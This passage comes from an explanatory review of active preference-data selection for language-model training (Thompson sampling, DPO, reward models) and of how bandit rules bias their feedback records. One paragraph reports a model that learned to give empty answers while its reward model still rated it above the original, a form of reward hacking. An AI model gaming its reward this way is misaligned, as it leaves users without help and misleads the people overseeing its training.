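| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as rated by the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
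| Always Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, double Thompson sampling was worse than random pairs for both. It found excellent answers, as intended, but the winner and loser differed by only about a quarter of a point. The two rules that look for large gaps chose pairs that differed by more than two and a half points, and they did far better with DPO. A model trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen either at random or by double Thompson sampling.

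A large part of the DPO gains comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the methods rank in the same order, with average gains of 0.083 for double reverse Thompson sampling, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 for double Thompson sampling. With DPO, double Thompson sampling also did worse than random pairs on three other sets of prompts, gaining 0.012 to 0.017 compared with 0.033 to 0.052.

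The evidence on reward models is weaker. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward-model gain was 0.277 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs in the main comparison. The repeats may have used settings tuned for DPO, which would explain some of the drop. The two methods' DPO gains also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but remained more than twice the gain from random pairs.

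Even the DPO results don't show that uncertainty estimates were necessary. The last row of the table uses delta learning, which pairs a larger model with a smaller one and needs neither an ensemble nor a judge. It had the highest DPO gain, although it was far behind on reward models. The comparison also lacks a rule that pairs the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers under an ordinary reward model, so it isn't clear how much of the two gap-seeking rules' performance comes from their uncertainty estimates and how much from the gap alone.

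### Possible reasons for the conflict

The experiments differ in too many ways for any single difference to explain the results.

| | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues | *ActiveUltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt | 100 | 16 | 30 |
| Source of candidates | One fixed model | The model in training | 30 fixed models |
| Heads in the ensemble | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Simulated rater | Reward model that makes random errors | Reward model that makes random errors | Language model that rates each answer |
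| Use of the judgments | Reward model picks the best of 100 answers | Reward model trains the language model as judgments arrive | DPO or a new reward model after collection |
| Final test | The same simulated rater | The same simulated rater | Separate benchmarks |

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested part of this explanation, the use of the data, by training on the same datasets with IPO and SimPO, alternatives to DPO with different loss functions. Under IPO, double Thompson sampling gained 0.128 and random pairs 0.123, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Under SimPO, double Thompson sampling was again behind, gaining 0.103 against 0.166 for random pairs. Double reverse Thompson sampling gained 0.158 under IPO and 0.181 under SimPO, a much smaller lead over random pairs than under DPO. The training method therefore has a large effect on which pairs are best.

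Infomax's results varied even more. Under IPO, its data lowered the average score by 0.264, and the model's score on the maths benchmark fell from 0.758 to almost zero. Yet infomax produced one of the better datasets for training a reward model. This fits the success of Asghari and colleagues, who also used infomax judgments to train a reward model, which then trained the language model. The link is an inference, because nobody has compared training directly on infomax judgments with training through a reward model in one experiment.

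The choice of training method can't explain everything, because double Thompson sampling also did worse than random pairs for reward models. The final test may be part of the reason. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model to find the best of 100 answers from a model whose answers it had already been trained on. A reward model can do well on that test without ranking poor answers correctly, as long as it never puts one first, and double Thompson sampling concentrates on comparisons between the best answers. RewardBench 2 covers matters such as safety, factual accuracy and maths, so training on a wider range of answers is probably more useful there. This explanation is also untested.

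*ActiveUltraFeedback* repeated double reverse Thompson sampling with smaller pools of models. The DPO gain was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, 0.073 with the 15 smallest, and only 0.017 with the 15 largest. The method selects pairs of responses with large gaps in quality, so it evidently needs a pool that produces such pairs.

In both Google experiments, one model wrote all the candidates for a prompt, so the gaps between them were probably smaller. Smaller gaps would reduce the advantage of gap-seeking rules, but they don't show that double Thompson sampling would beat random pairs. The researchers never tested double Thompson sampling with a smaller pool. It may have done badly with 30 models because the largest ones could supply both answers almost every time, and the judge rated nearly all of their answers highly.

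Infomax did badly with DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the models that wrote the candidates stayed fixed. This fits the idea that updating the language model helps infomax by making weak answers rarer, but none of the three experiments isolated that effect. Updates also can't explain why double Thompson sampling succeeded in 2024 and failed in 2026, because the candidates came from fixed models both times.

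The Google simulators judge a pair of answers by scoring each one and then picking one at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry model. In the 2024 experiment, two judgments of the same pair agreed 62% of the time on average, about the rate expected if one answer were picked 75% of the time. Double Thompson sampling still did well, so random errors in close contests don't by themselves make the pairs it selects useless.

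The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* always favours the answer it rates higher, however small the difference, so its mistakes are more likely to be consistent. When both answers score above 4.5, the winner may depend mostly on the judge's particular preferences. The judge agreed with human labels 62.7% of the time on a benchmark. The researchers compared the accuracy of several judges but didn't repeat the selection experiment with them, so the judge's role in the conflict remains an inference.

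Using the same simulator for training and testing also lets a system earn a high win rate by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* gives an extreme example, in which a small Gemma model trained on judgments from a safety reward model gradually stopped answering. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, but the reward model still rated the trained model above the original more than 70% of the time. Nothing suggests that the Google models failed in this way, but their win rates can't rule out milder forms of the problem. *ActiveUltraFeedback* is less exposed to it because it uses separate benchmarks for testing.

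### Later tests

*Random Is Hard to Beat* found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO. It tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and used several judges. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random pairs led to higher win rates than active selection for all three models tested, by 85% to 66% in the largest case.

This is only indirect evidence about ensembles, because the active method did not measure uncertainty about what raters prefer. It looked for large gaps in score, which had worked well in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but all the candidates came from one small model. The lack of benefit fits the finding that gap-seeking rules need a varied pool.

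Active selection did help when training was unstable. With random pairs and the safety reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks, and results varied greatly between seeds. With active selection, its average score hardly changed. The difference between random and active selection was far smaller for the other two models, which suggests that active selection may be more useful for preventing occasional collapse than for reducing the number of judgments needed.

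Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, found more support for ensembles. Their system also uses online DPO, with 20 candidates per prompt from the current model, but it first decides whether a prompt needs a rater at all. Each head votes for its favourite answer, and the system calculates the entropy of the votes,

−[p(1) × ln p(1) + … + p(N) × ln p(N)],

where p(j) is the share of heads that vote for answer j and answers with no votes count as zero. If ten heads all choose the same answer, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is 0.69, and if each chooses a different one, it is 2.30. In each batch, the system sends the prompts with the most disagreement to the rater. For the others, the ensemble supplies the label.

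The system also removes pairs that the heads consistently predict to be close to even. It calculates the uncertainty of each head's prediction separately and averages the results. If all heads give a 50% chance, the system removes the pair. If half give 90% and half give 10%, it keeps the pair, because each head predicts a clear result and the rater can show which group is right. This filter removes many of the close contests between strong answers, a type of pair that did badly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

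For the same number of questions to the rater, AERO had higher win rates than ordinary online DPO with random pairs, an optimistic rule and the SEA system. Its margin was large over random pairs and smaller over SEA. Singhal and colleagues ran the test with three seeds on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and once on an 8-billion-parameter model. AERO also trains on labels from its own ensemble, so it uses more training pairs per question than online DPO. Some of its advantage may therefore come from extra training data instead of better questions. The rater was again a reward model, which also measured the final win rate.

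Uncertainty estimates have a clearer advantage when the options are fixed. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) studies how to learn which of several language models is best for each kind of prompt. Its rule compares two models more often when the result is more uncertain, and it can work with feedback that arrives in batches. In simulations and on three existing benchmark datasets, the rule identified the best models with significantly fewer comparisons than uniform selection. Every comparison draws on the same few models, so evidence about each one accumulates much faster than it would for a new answer. The goal is also to minimize simple regret, because only the final choice of model for each kind of prompt counts.

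### What the estimates cost

The ensemble adds little computation in all three main experiments because its small heads share one large model, which processes each answer only once. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the 100 heads and their supporting networks added well under 5% to the parameter count. Dwaracherla and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about ten heads. An ensemble of completely separate reward models would need far more computation, since each model would have to process every answer.

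Generating the candidates takes much more compute than estimating uncertainty. For the 60,000 prompts in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generation took about 600 GPU hours, while the active learning loop, including the ensemble, took 32. Rating all the answers took another 600, but the researchers rated the full pool only to compare many selection rules. Rating just the two selected answers for each prompt would take about 40.

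*Random Is Hard to Beat* measured a much larger relative overhead. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random pairs. The method had no ensemble, so the extra time came from generating and scoring the extra candidates.

Whether this is too expensive depends on the price of a judgment. Suppose a judgment costs h, active selection adds a computing cost of c to each one, and the developer needs only 1/f as many judgments. Active selection then saves money if

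c < (f − 1) × h.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generation and the learning loop took about 37 GPU-seconds per prompt, or about 3 cents if GPU time costs $3 an hour. If a human judgment costs $1, active selection would pay for itself by saving just over 3% of the judgments. Double Thompson sampling saved none in that experiment, so the 3 cents per prompt would have been wasted.

When the judge is a model instead of a person, the extra computing for active selection can cancel out the benefit of needing fewer judgments. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generating and rating two random answers takes about 5 GPU-seconds per prompt, while generating 30 answers, selecting two and rating them takes about 40. Active selection therefore saves computing only if it needs less than an eighth as many prompts. The paper's best selection rules needed between a sixth and a twelfth as many pairs for DPO, so they would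 use roughly as much computing as random selection.

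## Do real raters behave as the rules assume?

The three large comparisons of selection rules for language models used models as raters, so they can't show how the rules cope with people. The available studies with people are smaller and mostly concern short lists of fixed options. They still put the rules' shared assumptions to the test:

- Tastes are stable, so an option's like rate will be the same next month as it is today.
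- Raters are alike, so one record can hold everybody's reactions.
- Feedback reflects quality, so the option with the most likes is also the best one for the developer's purpose.

Even raters who met all three conditions would leave a misleading record, because the rules stop collecting evidence about options that start badly.

### Helpfulness ratings and learning

*AXIS* (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2016) used Thompson sampling to choose explanations for four maths problems. The 150 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. After each problem, they could write an explanation for later participants, rate an earlier one from 1 to 10, or both. A filter kept only explanations longer than 60 characters whose writers claimed above-average knowledge and expected to help others. For each problem, 9 to 12 of the 60 to 72 explanations passed.

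The system treated each rating as ten likes or dislikes, so a 7 added seven likes and three dislikes. New explanations started at Beta(19, 1), as if they had already received a 9 and a 10. This optimistic prior ensured each one got some early showings. Two ratings of 5 would move an explanation to Beta(29, 11) and lower its expected rating from 9.5 to 7.25.

The conversion assumes that raters mostly agree. With ten likes or dislikes and a like rate of 0.7, the number of likes has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the posterior would be little more than half as wide as it should be, and the system would drop explanations too soon.

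The researchers then tested the explanations on 524 new people, who rated those AXIS favoured 6.83 on average, compared with 6.03 for those the filter had rejected. People who saw the favoured explanations also learned more. Their accuracy rose by 12 percentage points from the original problems to the later test, compared with 2.7 points for people who saw only the answers and about 2 points for those who saw rejected explanations. The results did not differ significantly from those of explanations written by an experienced instructional designer.

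Higher ratings therefore went with more learning. But a filter based on length and the writers' own opinions had removed the rejected explanations before any learner rated them. The experiment doesn't show how much Thompson sampling improved on the filter alone, or whether the highest-rated explanations in the pool taught best.

### A robot with three definitions of success

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of feedback matters. They had a small talking robot give directions and chat with visitors in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. Thompson sampling with Beta posteriors chose among six speaking styles, each combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

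The system was run separately with three definitions of success. For one definition, visitors supplied the ratings. For the other two, three researchers watched the conversations remotely and decided by majority whether each one met the definition. Each run had about 480 encounters, and the first 30 or so were used to try every style a few times.

| Definition of success | Style shown most | Style with the highest success rate |
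|---|---|---|
| Visitor's rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal, detailed (50% of encounters) | Normal, concise (63%) |
| Conversation ended with thanks or a farewell | Normal, concise (31%) | Normal, concise (39%) |
| Conversation had at least two turns | Slow, concise (42%) | Fast, detailed (60%) |

A long conversation can mean that the visitor is interested or that the first answer was unclear. A system that counts turns would favour the robot's style in both cases. None of the selection rules can distinguish the two, because they all define quality by the feedback.

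The differences between the runs are less certain than they look in the table. Each definition had only one run, on particular days and floors of the mall, and some of the leading styles were nearly tied. Slow, concise speech succeeded 59.6% of the time under the two-turn definition, and fast, detailed speech succeeded 59.8% of the time.

Visitors also differed in how they rated the same style. With the slow, concise style, the odds of a high rating were about a fifth as large for people on their own as for groups. With normal, detailed speech, this difference disappeared. The evidence is weak because the analysis of ratings tested 41 effects and found five significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

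### Captions, careless clicks and near-ties

Jamieson, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *NEXT*, argue that researchers have to collect new data to compare methods that choose their own questions. An existing dataset can't show how people would respond to the questions a new method asks. Jamieson and Davis (2015), in *Active Learning in the Era of Big Data*, add that fatigue and differences between raters are impossible to simulate faithfully.

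One experiment compared five selection methods for finding the best of 25 captions for a *New Yorker* cartoon. The best caption was the one with the highest Borda score, which is the average chance of beating another caption from the list. Each of 1,250 people was paid 15 cents to make 25 choices between two captions. For every choice, the system picked one of the five methods at random, and only that method learned from the answer. Each method therefore received about 6,250 judgments from the same population.

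The five methods' top-five lists contained only eight different captions. Another 1,497 people each voted for the funniest of the eight, and the results broadly agreed with the methods' rankings. For the leading captions, Thompson sampling and an optimistic rule had about half the uncertainty of the other methods, including random selection. Jamieson and Davis conclude that these two could reach the same confidence with a quarter of the judgments. The vote is only a partial check, because it couldn't reveal a good caption that all five methods had missed.

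The full contest is much larger, with about 5,000 captions a week, which readers rate on a three-step scale (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017, *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*). Most captions average close to zero, so their ratings vary little. Many optimistic rules assume the worst possible noise anyway and keep testing captions that almost nobody finds funny. Mankoff and colleagues instead use bounds that tighten near zero. In an idealised case with a perfect best caption and evenly spaced rivals, the number of judgments needed for n captions then grows as n × ln n instead of n². For 5,000 captions, that is about 43,000 judgments instead of 25 million, ignoring constant factors.

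The Beta posterior makes a similar adjustment by itself. After 40 showings, its standard deviation is 0.04 for an option with two likes and 0.08 for one with twenty.

Comparisons between good options are harder. For *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022), Yan, Luo and colleagues collected more than 10,000 judgments on search results. They distinguish careless mistakes, which training can reduce, from real differences of opinion, which it can't. For the query "Who is Jaffe?", two of the best results were short biographies of different actors with that surname, so there is no reason to expect raters to agree on which is better.

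Methods that repeat a comparison until one side clearly wins can run for a very long time when two options are nearly tied. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 51-to-49 preference, a developer would need about 20,000 judgments. Yan and colleagues wanted a different person for every repeat of a pair and paid nearly 36 cents per judgment. At that price, finding the better option would cost about $7,000 and make almost no difference to users.

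The assumption that preferences are transitive held up better. Yan and colleagues cite evidence that this is very nearly true of dedicated assessors, who usually prefer one result to a third if they prefer the first to a second and the second to the third. This supports giving each option a single score, at least in search.

### Why selective showing distorts the record

Suppose an option has a true like rate of 0.5 and its rival has a known rate of 0.3. The system tries the option first and keeps showing it until its average falls below 0.3, then drops it for good. In half of all runs, the first rater dislikes the option, so its average stays at 0. In the other half, the average either settles at 0.5 or later falls below 0.3 and stays there because the option is dropped. The final estimate therefore averages at most 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 across runs, even though every rater was honest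 and the like rate never changed.

This is the statistical side of lock-in. Further showings correct a lucky start, but an unlucky start prevents those showings from happening.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the problem is general. They require two conditions:

- With the same number of showings, a higher average never makes the system less likely to show an option.
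- When the system doesn't show an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it shows.

If both conditions hold, the expected average of every option is at or below its true rate. It equals the true rate only if the option's results don't affect how often the system shows it. Nie and colleagues show that greedy, epsilon-greedy, a common optimistic rule and Thompson sampling all meet the conditions.

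They also give an exact example. The system shows two options once each, then shows the one that did better again, choosing the first if they tie. With true rates of m₁ and m₂, the errors in their average estimates are

−½ × m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ and −½ × m₂ × (1 − m₂) × (1 − m₁).

Suppose the writing assistant did this with A (0.6) as the first option and B (0.7) as the second. After just three showings, A's estimate would average 0.516 and B's 0.658, both lower than the true values.

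Nie and colleagues simulated two options with true averages of 1.0 and 0.75 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. With greedy selection, the estimates were too low by 0.32 after 16 showings and still too low by 0.20 after 1,000. With epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1, the error was 0.25 after 16 showings but practically zero in long runs.

The estimate for any particular option is too low on average, but the current leader's estimate is usually too high. A developer who looks only at the top of the ranking will therefore tend to expect too much of the leader.

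The mall robot's records may contain the same distortion. Song and colleagues also ran the robot for 450 encounters in which it showed every style about equally often.

| Style and definition of success | Thompson sampling | Equal showing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, concise: high rating | 62 of 98 (63%) | 49 of 78 (63%) |
| Fast, concise: high rating | 6 of 16 (38%) | 56 of 76 (74%) |
| Slow, detailed: thanks or farewell | 0 of 9 (0%) | 21 of 72 (29%) |
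| Fast, detailed: thanks or farewell | 0 of 8 (0%) | 35 of 74 (47%) |

The styles that Thompson sampling rarely showed look far worse in its records than in the equal-showing data. But Song and colleagues call the comparison unfair, because most of the Thompson data came from weekdays and most of the other data from holidays. Results also differed for some frequently shown styles, such as slow, concise speech, which led to two turns in 60% of encounters with Thompson sampling and 41% with equal showing. Selective showing therefore can't explain all the differences, and we can't separate its effect from that of different visitors with these data.

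### Lost statistical power

Showing options unevenly also makes it harder to tell whether one is really better. If two options have similar like rates, splitting 100 showings 90 to 10 leaves the estimated difference between those rates as uncertain as splitting 36 showings evenly.

Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019), in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, simulated experiments with two teaching methods to measure the loss of statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. They chose sample sizes at which splitting students evenly would give 80% power. With Thompson sampling and success-or-failure outcomes, power fell to 57%. Doubling the number of students raised it to 79%.

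When the two methods were equally good, standard tests found a difference in 9.4% of the runs that used Thompson sampling, compared with 5.0% of those that used an even split. A Bayesian analysis of the same data also tended to find differences that did not exist.

Thompson sampling still benefited students. In one comparison with 176 students, it gave the worse method to an average of 15, compared with 45 when an ordinary experiment on the first 88 was followed by a switch to the method with the better results. More data restored the statistical power but did not remove the bias. Even with eleven times the original sample size, the Thompson sampling data gave an estimated success rate of 0.28 for the worse method, when the true rate was 0.35.

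In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021) used Thompson sampling in three university classes. Instructors valued the chance to give students better material quickly but worried about what they could conclude from the results. In simulations based on such experiments, statistical power fell from 80% to 56% when the two options had success rates of 0.45 and 0.55, and the false positive rate rose from 5% to as much as 13%.

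This matters less to a developer who only wants to show good answers, because confusing two nearly equal styles has little effect on users. It matters more to anyone who reuses the records to train a reward model, report which style people prefer, or decide what to build next.

### Keeping the record usable

The simplest remedy is to give every option a minimum chance of appearing. The writing assistant could pick a style at random for 15% of showings and use Thompson sampling for the rest, so that each style always had at least a 5% chance. Once B was the clear favourite, the random showings would lose about 20 likes per 1,000, but no style's estimate could stop updating after a bad start.

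The system should also log the probability with which it showed each option. An analyst can then use inverse probability weighting, which divides each reaction by the probability of showing that option. To estimate the like rate of a style with a 5% chance of being shown, the analyst counts each like for it as 20 and each showing of another style as zero, then divides the sum by the total number of showings. An option with like rate m and display probability p contributes p × m/p = m per showing on average, so the estimate is unbiased. This method can't estimate the like rate of an option with p = 0, because that option gets no reactions.

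However, weighting makes estimates noisier. If style B has a 1 in 30 chance of being displayed at each of 900 showings, its weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the plain average of about 30 reactions. In tests by Nie and colleagues with epsilon-greedy data, weighting removed the bias but made the mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times as large. Williams and colleagues found that weighting corrected the averages but barely improved statistical power or the false positive rate.

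There are several alternatives, each with its own cost:

- The system can collect two reactions at every step, use one to choose what to show next and keep the other for analysis. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of each task.
- Nie and colleagues developed a statistical model that accounts for how the rule made its choices. In their short simulations, it removed at least 82% of the bias and also reduced the mean squared error. But the developer has to add random noise to the rule before collecting the data.
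- Williams and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with two equal options to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. A test based on this kept false positives at 5% but had a power of only 17%.

For most systems, the most practical choice is to show options at random some of the time, over the same period as the main rule is in use. If the robot had given every option an equal chance of being shown in some encounters each day, weekdays and holidays would have affected the data from those encounters and the data from the rest in the same way.

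### When tastes or raters change

When tastes change, discounting old feedback helps the system to catch up. With a discount factor λ, each new reaction to an option updates its Beta posterior as follows:

new a = λ × a + like, and new b = λ × b + dislike,

where "like" is 1 after a like and 0 otherwise, and "dislike" is the reverse. At λ = 0.99, the estimate for a style whose like rate dropped from 0.6 to 0.3 would reach 0.5 after about 40 showings, compared with 500 for the plain average in the earlier epsilon-greedy example. The price is that the estimate never settles. At a constant like rate of 0.6, it would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

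Song and colleagues describe this discounting formula but ran the robot without it. If the system discounts only the records of the option it has just shown, an option it has stopped showing keeps its old, narrow posterior and may never be shown again. To prevent this, the system has to discount the records of unseen options too, or give every option a minimum chance of being shown, which disappears if epsilon decays to zero.

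The rules differ in how well they recover from a change and in how easily an analyst can correct their records:

| Rule | Does a dropped option return if people start to like it? | Can display probabilities correct the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Only if the favourite's estimate falls far enough | No, because the other options have a probability of zero |
| Epsilon-greedy, fixed ε | Yes, at a steady rate | Yes, with a simple formula |
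| Softmax, fixed temperature | Yes, but rarely if its score is very low | Yes, but low-scored options need very large weights |
| Thompson sampling | Very slowly, unless old feedback fades | Yes, after calculating or simulating the probabilities |
| Infomax | Only if the reward-model heads disagree about it | Often not, because many pairs have a probability of zero |

A change in which raters arrive can look like a change in taste. Rafferty and colleagues simulated students who arrived in an order related to their ability, as might happen with homework when weaker students start early or late. The two teaching methods were equally good. When stronger students tended to come later, the false positive rate reached 95% in the most extreme case. The method with a lucky early lead got most of the later, stronger students, and their scores increased its lead. An even split avoids this because both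 methods get the same mix of students throughout.

Some evidence suggests that individual tastes are steadier than the mix of visitors. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, asked 13 people to reconsider their choices between screens that had divided a larger group almost evenly. The participants kept 92.7% of their choices, but they saw their earlier answers first, which probably made them less likely to switch.

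### Preferences that are still forming

People also may not know what they like until they have tried it. The assistive multi-armed bandit, a 2019 framework that Song and colleagues cite, treats the person as still learning their own preferences. An early dislike may reflect unfamiliarity more than the option's quality.

Suppose a new user likes style A 60% of the time, but likes style B 40% of the time for the first three showings and 70% of the time after that. A system that shows B once to each new user will record a like rate of 40% and drop B. Adding more users will only make this estimate more precise, and nobody will see B often enough to get used to it.

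None of the selection rules solves this problem, because they all give a person's first and fourth reactions equal weight. Extra random showings of B help little if they are spread over so many users that few see it repeatedly. The system would have to show B to the same person several times and give more weight to the later reactions. In the example, the first three showings lose 0.6 likes per user and each later showing gains 0.1, so it takes six later showings to make up the loss. For a user who leaves before then, A would have been the better choice.

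Asking people what they want is not a reliable substitute for having them judge options. Peng and colleagues built a system that learned people's tastes in app screens from eight choices. In a test with 12 new users, participants preferred its screens to ones based on their own written descriptions of their tastes.

### Opposite tastes in one record

A single record pooled across all users can be wrong for almost every one of them, even if it is accurate on average. Suppose everyone likes style A 60% of the time, while half of users like style B 90% of the time and the other half like it only 10% of the time. B's pooled like rate is 0.5, so the system settles on A and gets 600 likes per 1,000 showings. Showing each group its preferred style would get 750.

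More exploration can't fix this. After showing both styles enough times, a system that keeps one record per style will correctly find that A has the higher average like rate, but B's posterior will narrow around 0.5, which is neither group's like rate. Infomax has a related problem when two groups always disagree about a pair of answers. Every reward-model head will learn to predict an even split, and because the heads then agree, the system stops selecting the pairs that would reveal the difference between the groups.

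Peng and colleagues measured how common such disagreement is by having 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of generated app screens. On average, two people picked the same screen 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher for forms (72%) than for screens such as login pages and media players (54% to 57%). In written explanations, some people favoured light themes or simple layouts, while others wanted dark themes or more complete screens. Treating these differences as random errors would lose information about what each person wants.

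Keeping track of who is judging solves this problem. In the example with two groups, the assistant could show B to every new user once, at an average loss of 0.1 likes, then continue with B after a like and switch to A after a dislike. From the second showing on, the average like rate would be 0.71 instead of 0.60, so the second showing alone would make up for the loss.

Real tastes rarely divide so neatly. Peng and colleagues describe each new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users and adjust the weights after each of the eight choices. The same idea worked best with TutorDuel's simulated students, and here it worked with people, though only 12 of them.

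If the developer already knows something relevant about users, the system can include it in its estimates from the start. In simulations in *Balancing Student Success and Inferring Personalized Effects in Dynamic Experiments*, bandit rules that took students' characteristics into account improved outcomes for every subgroup. But each extra characteristic divides the feedback into smaller portions. Li, Yee and colleagues (2023) raise the concern that a system learning to personalise may be slower to adopt an option that is better for everyone. If the writing assistant kept separate records for ten groups that all preferred B, it would have to learn this separately for each group, from a tenth of the judgments.
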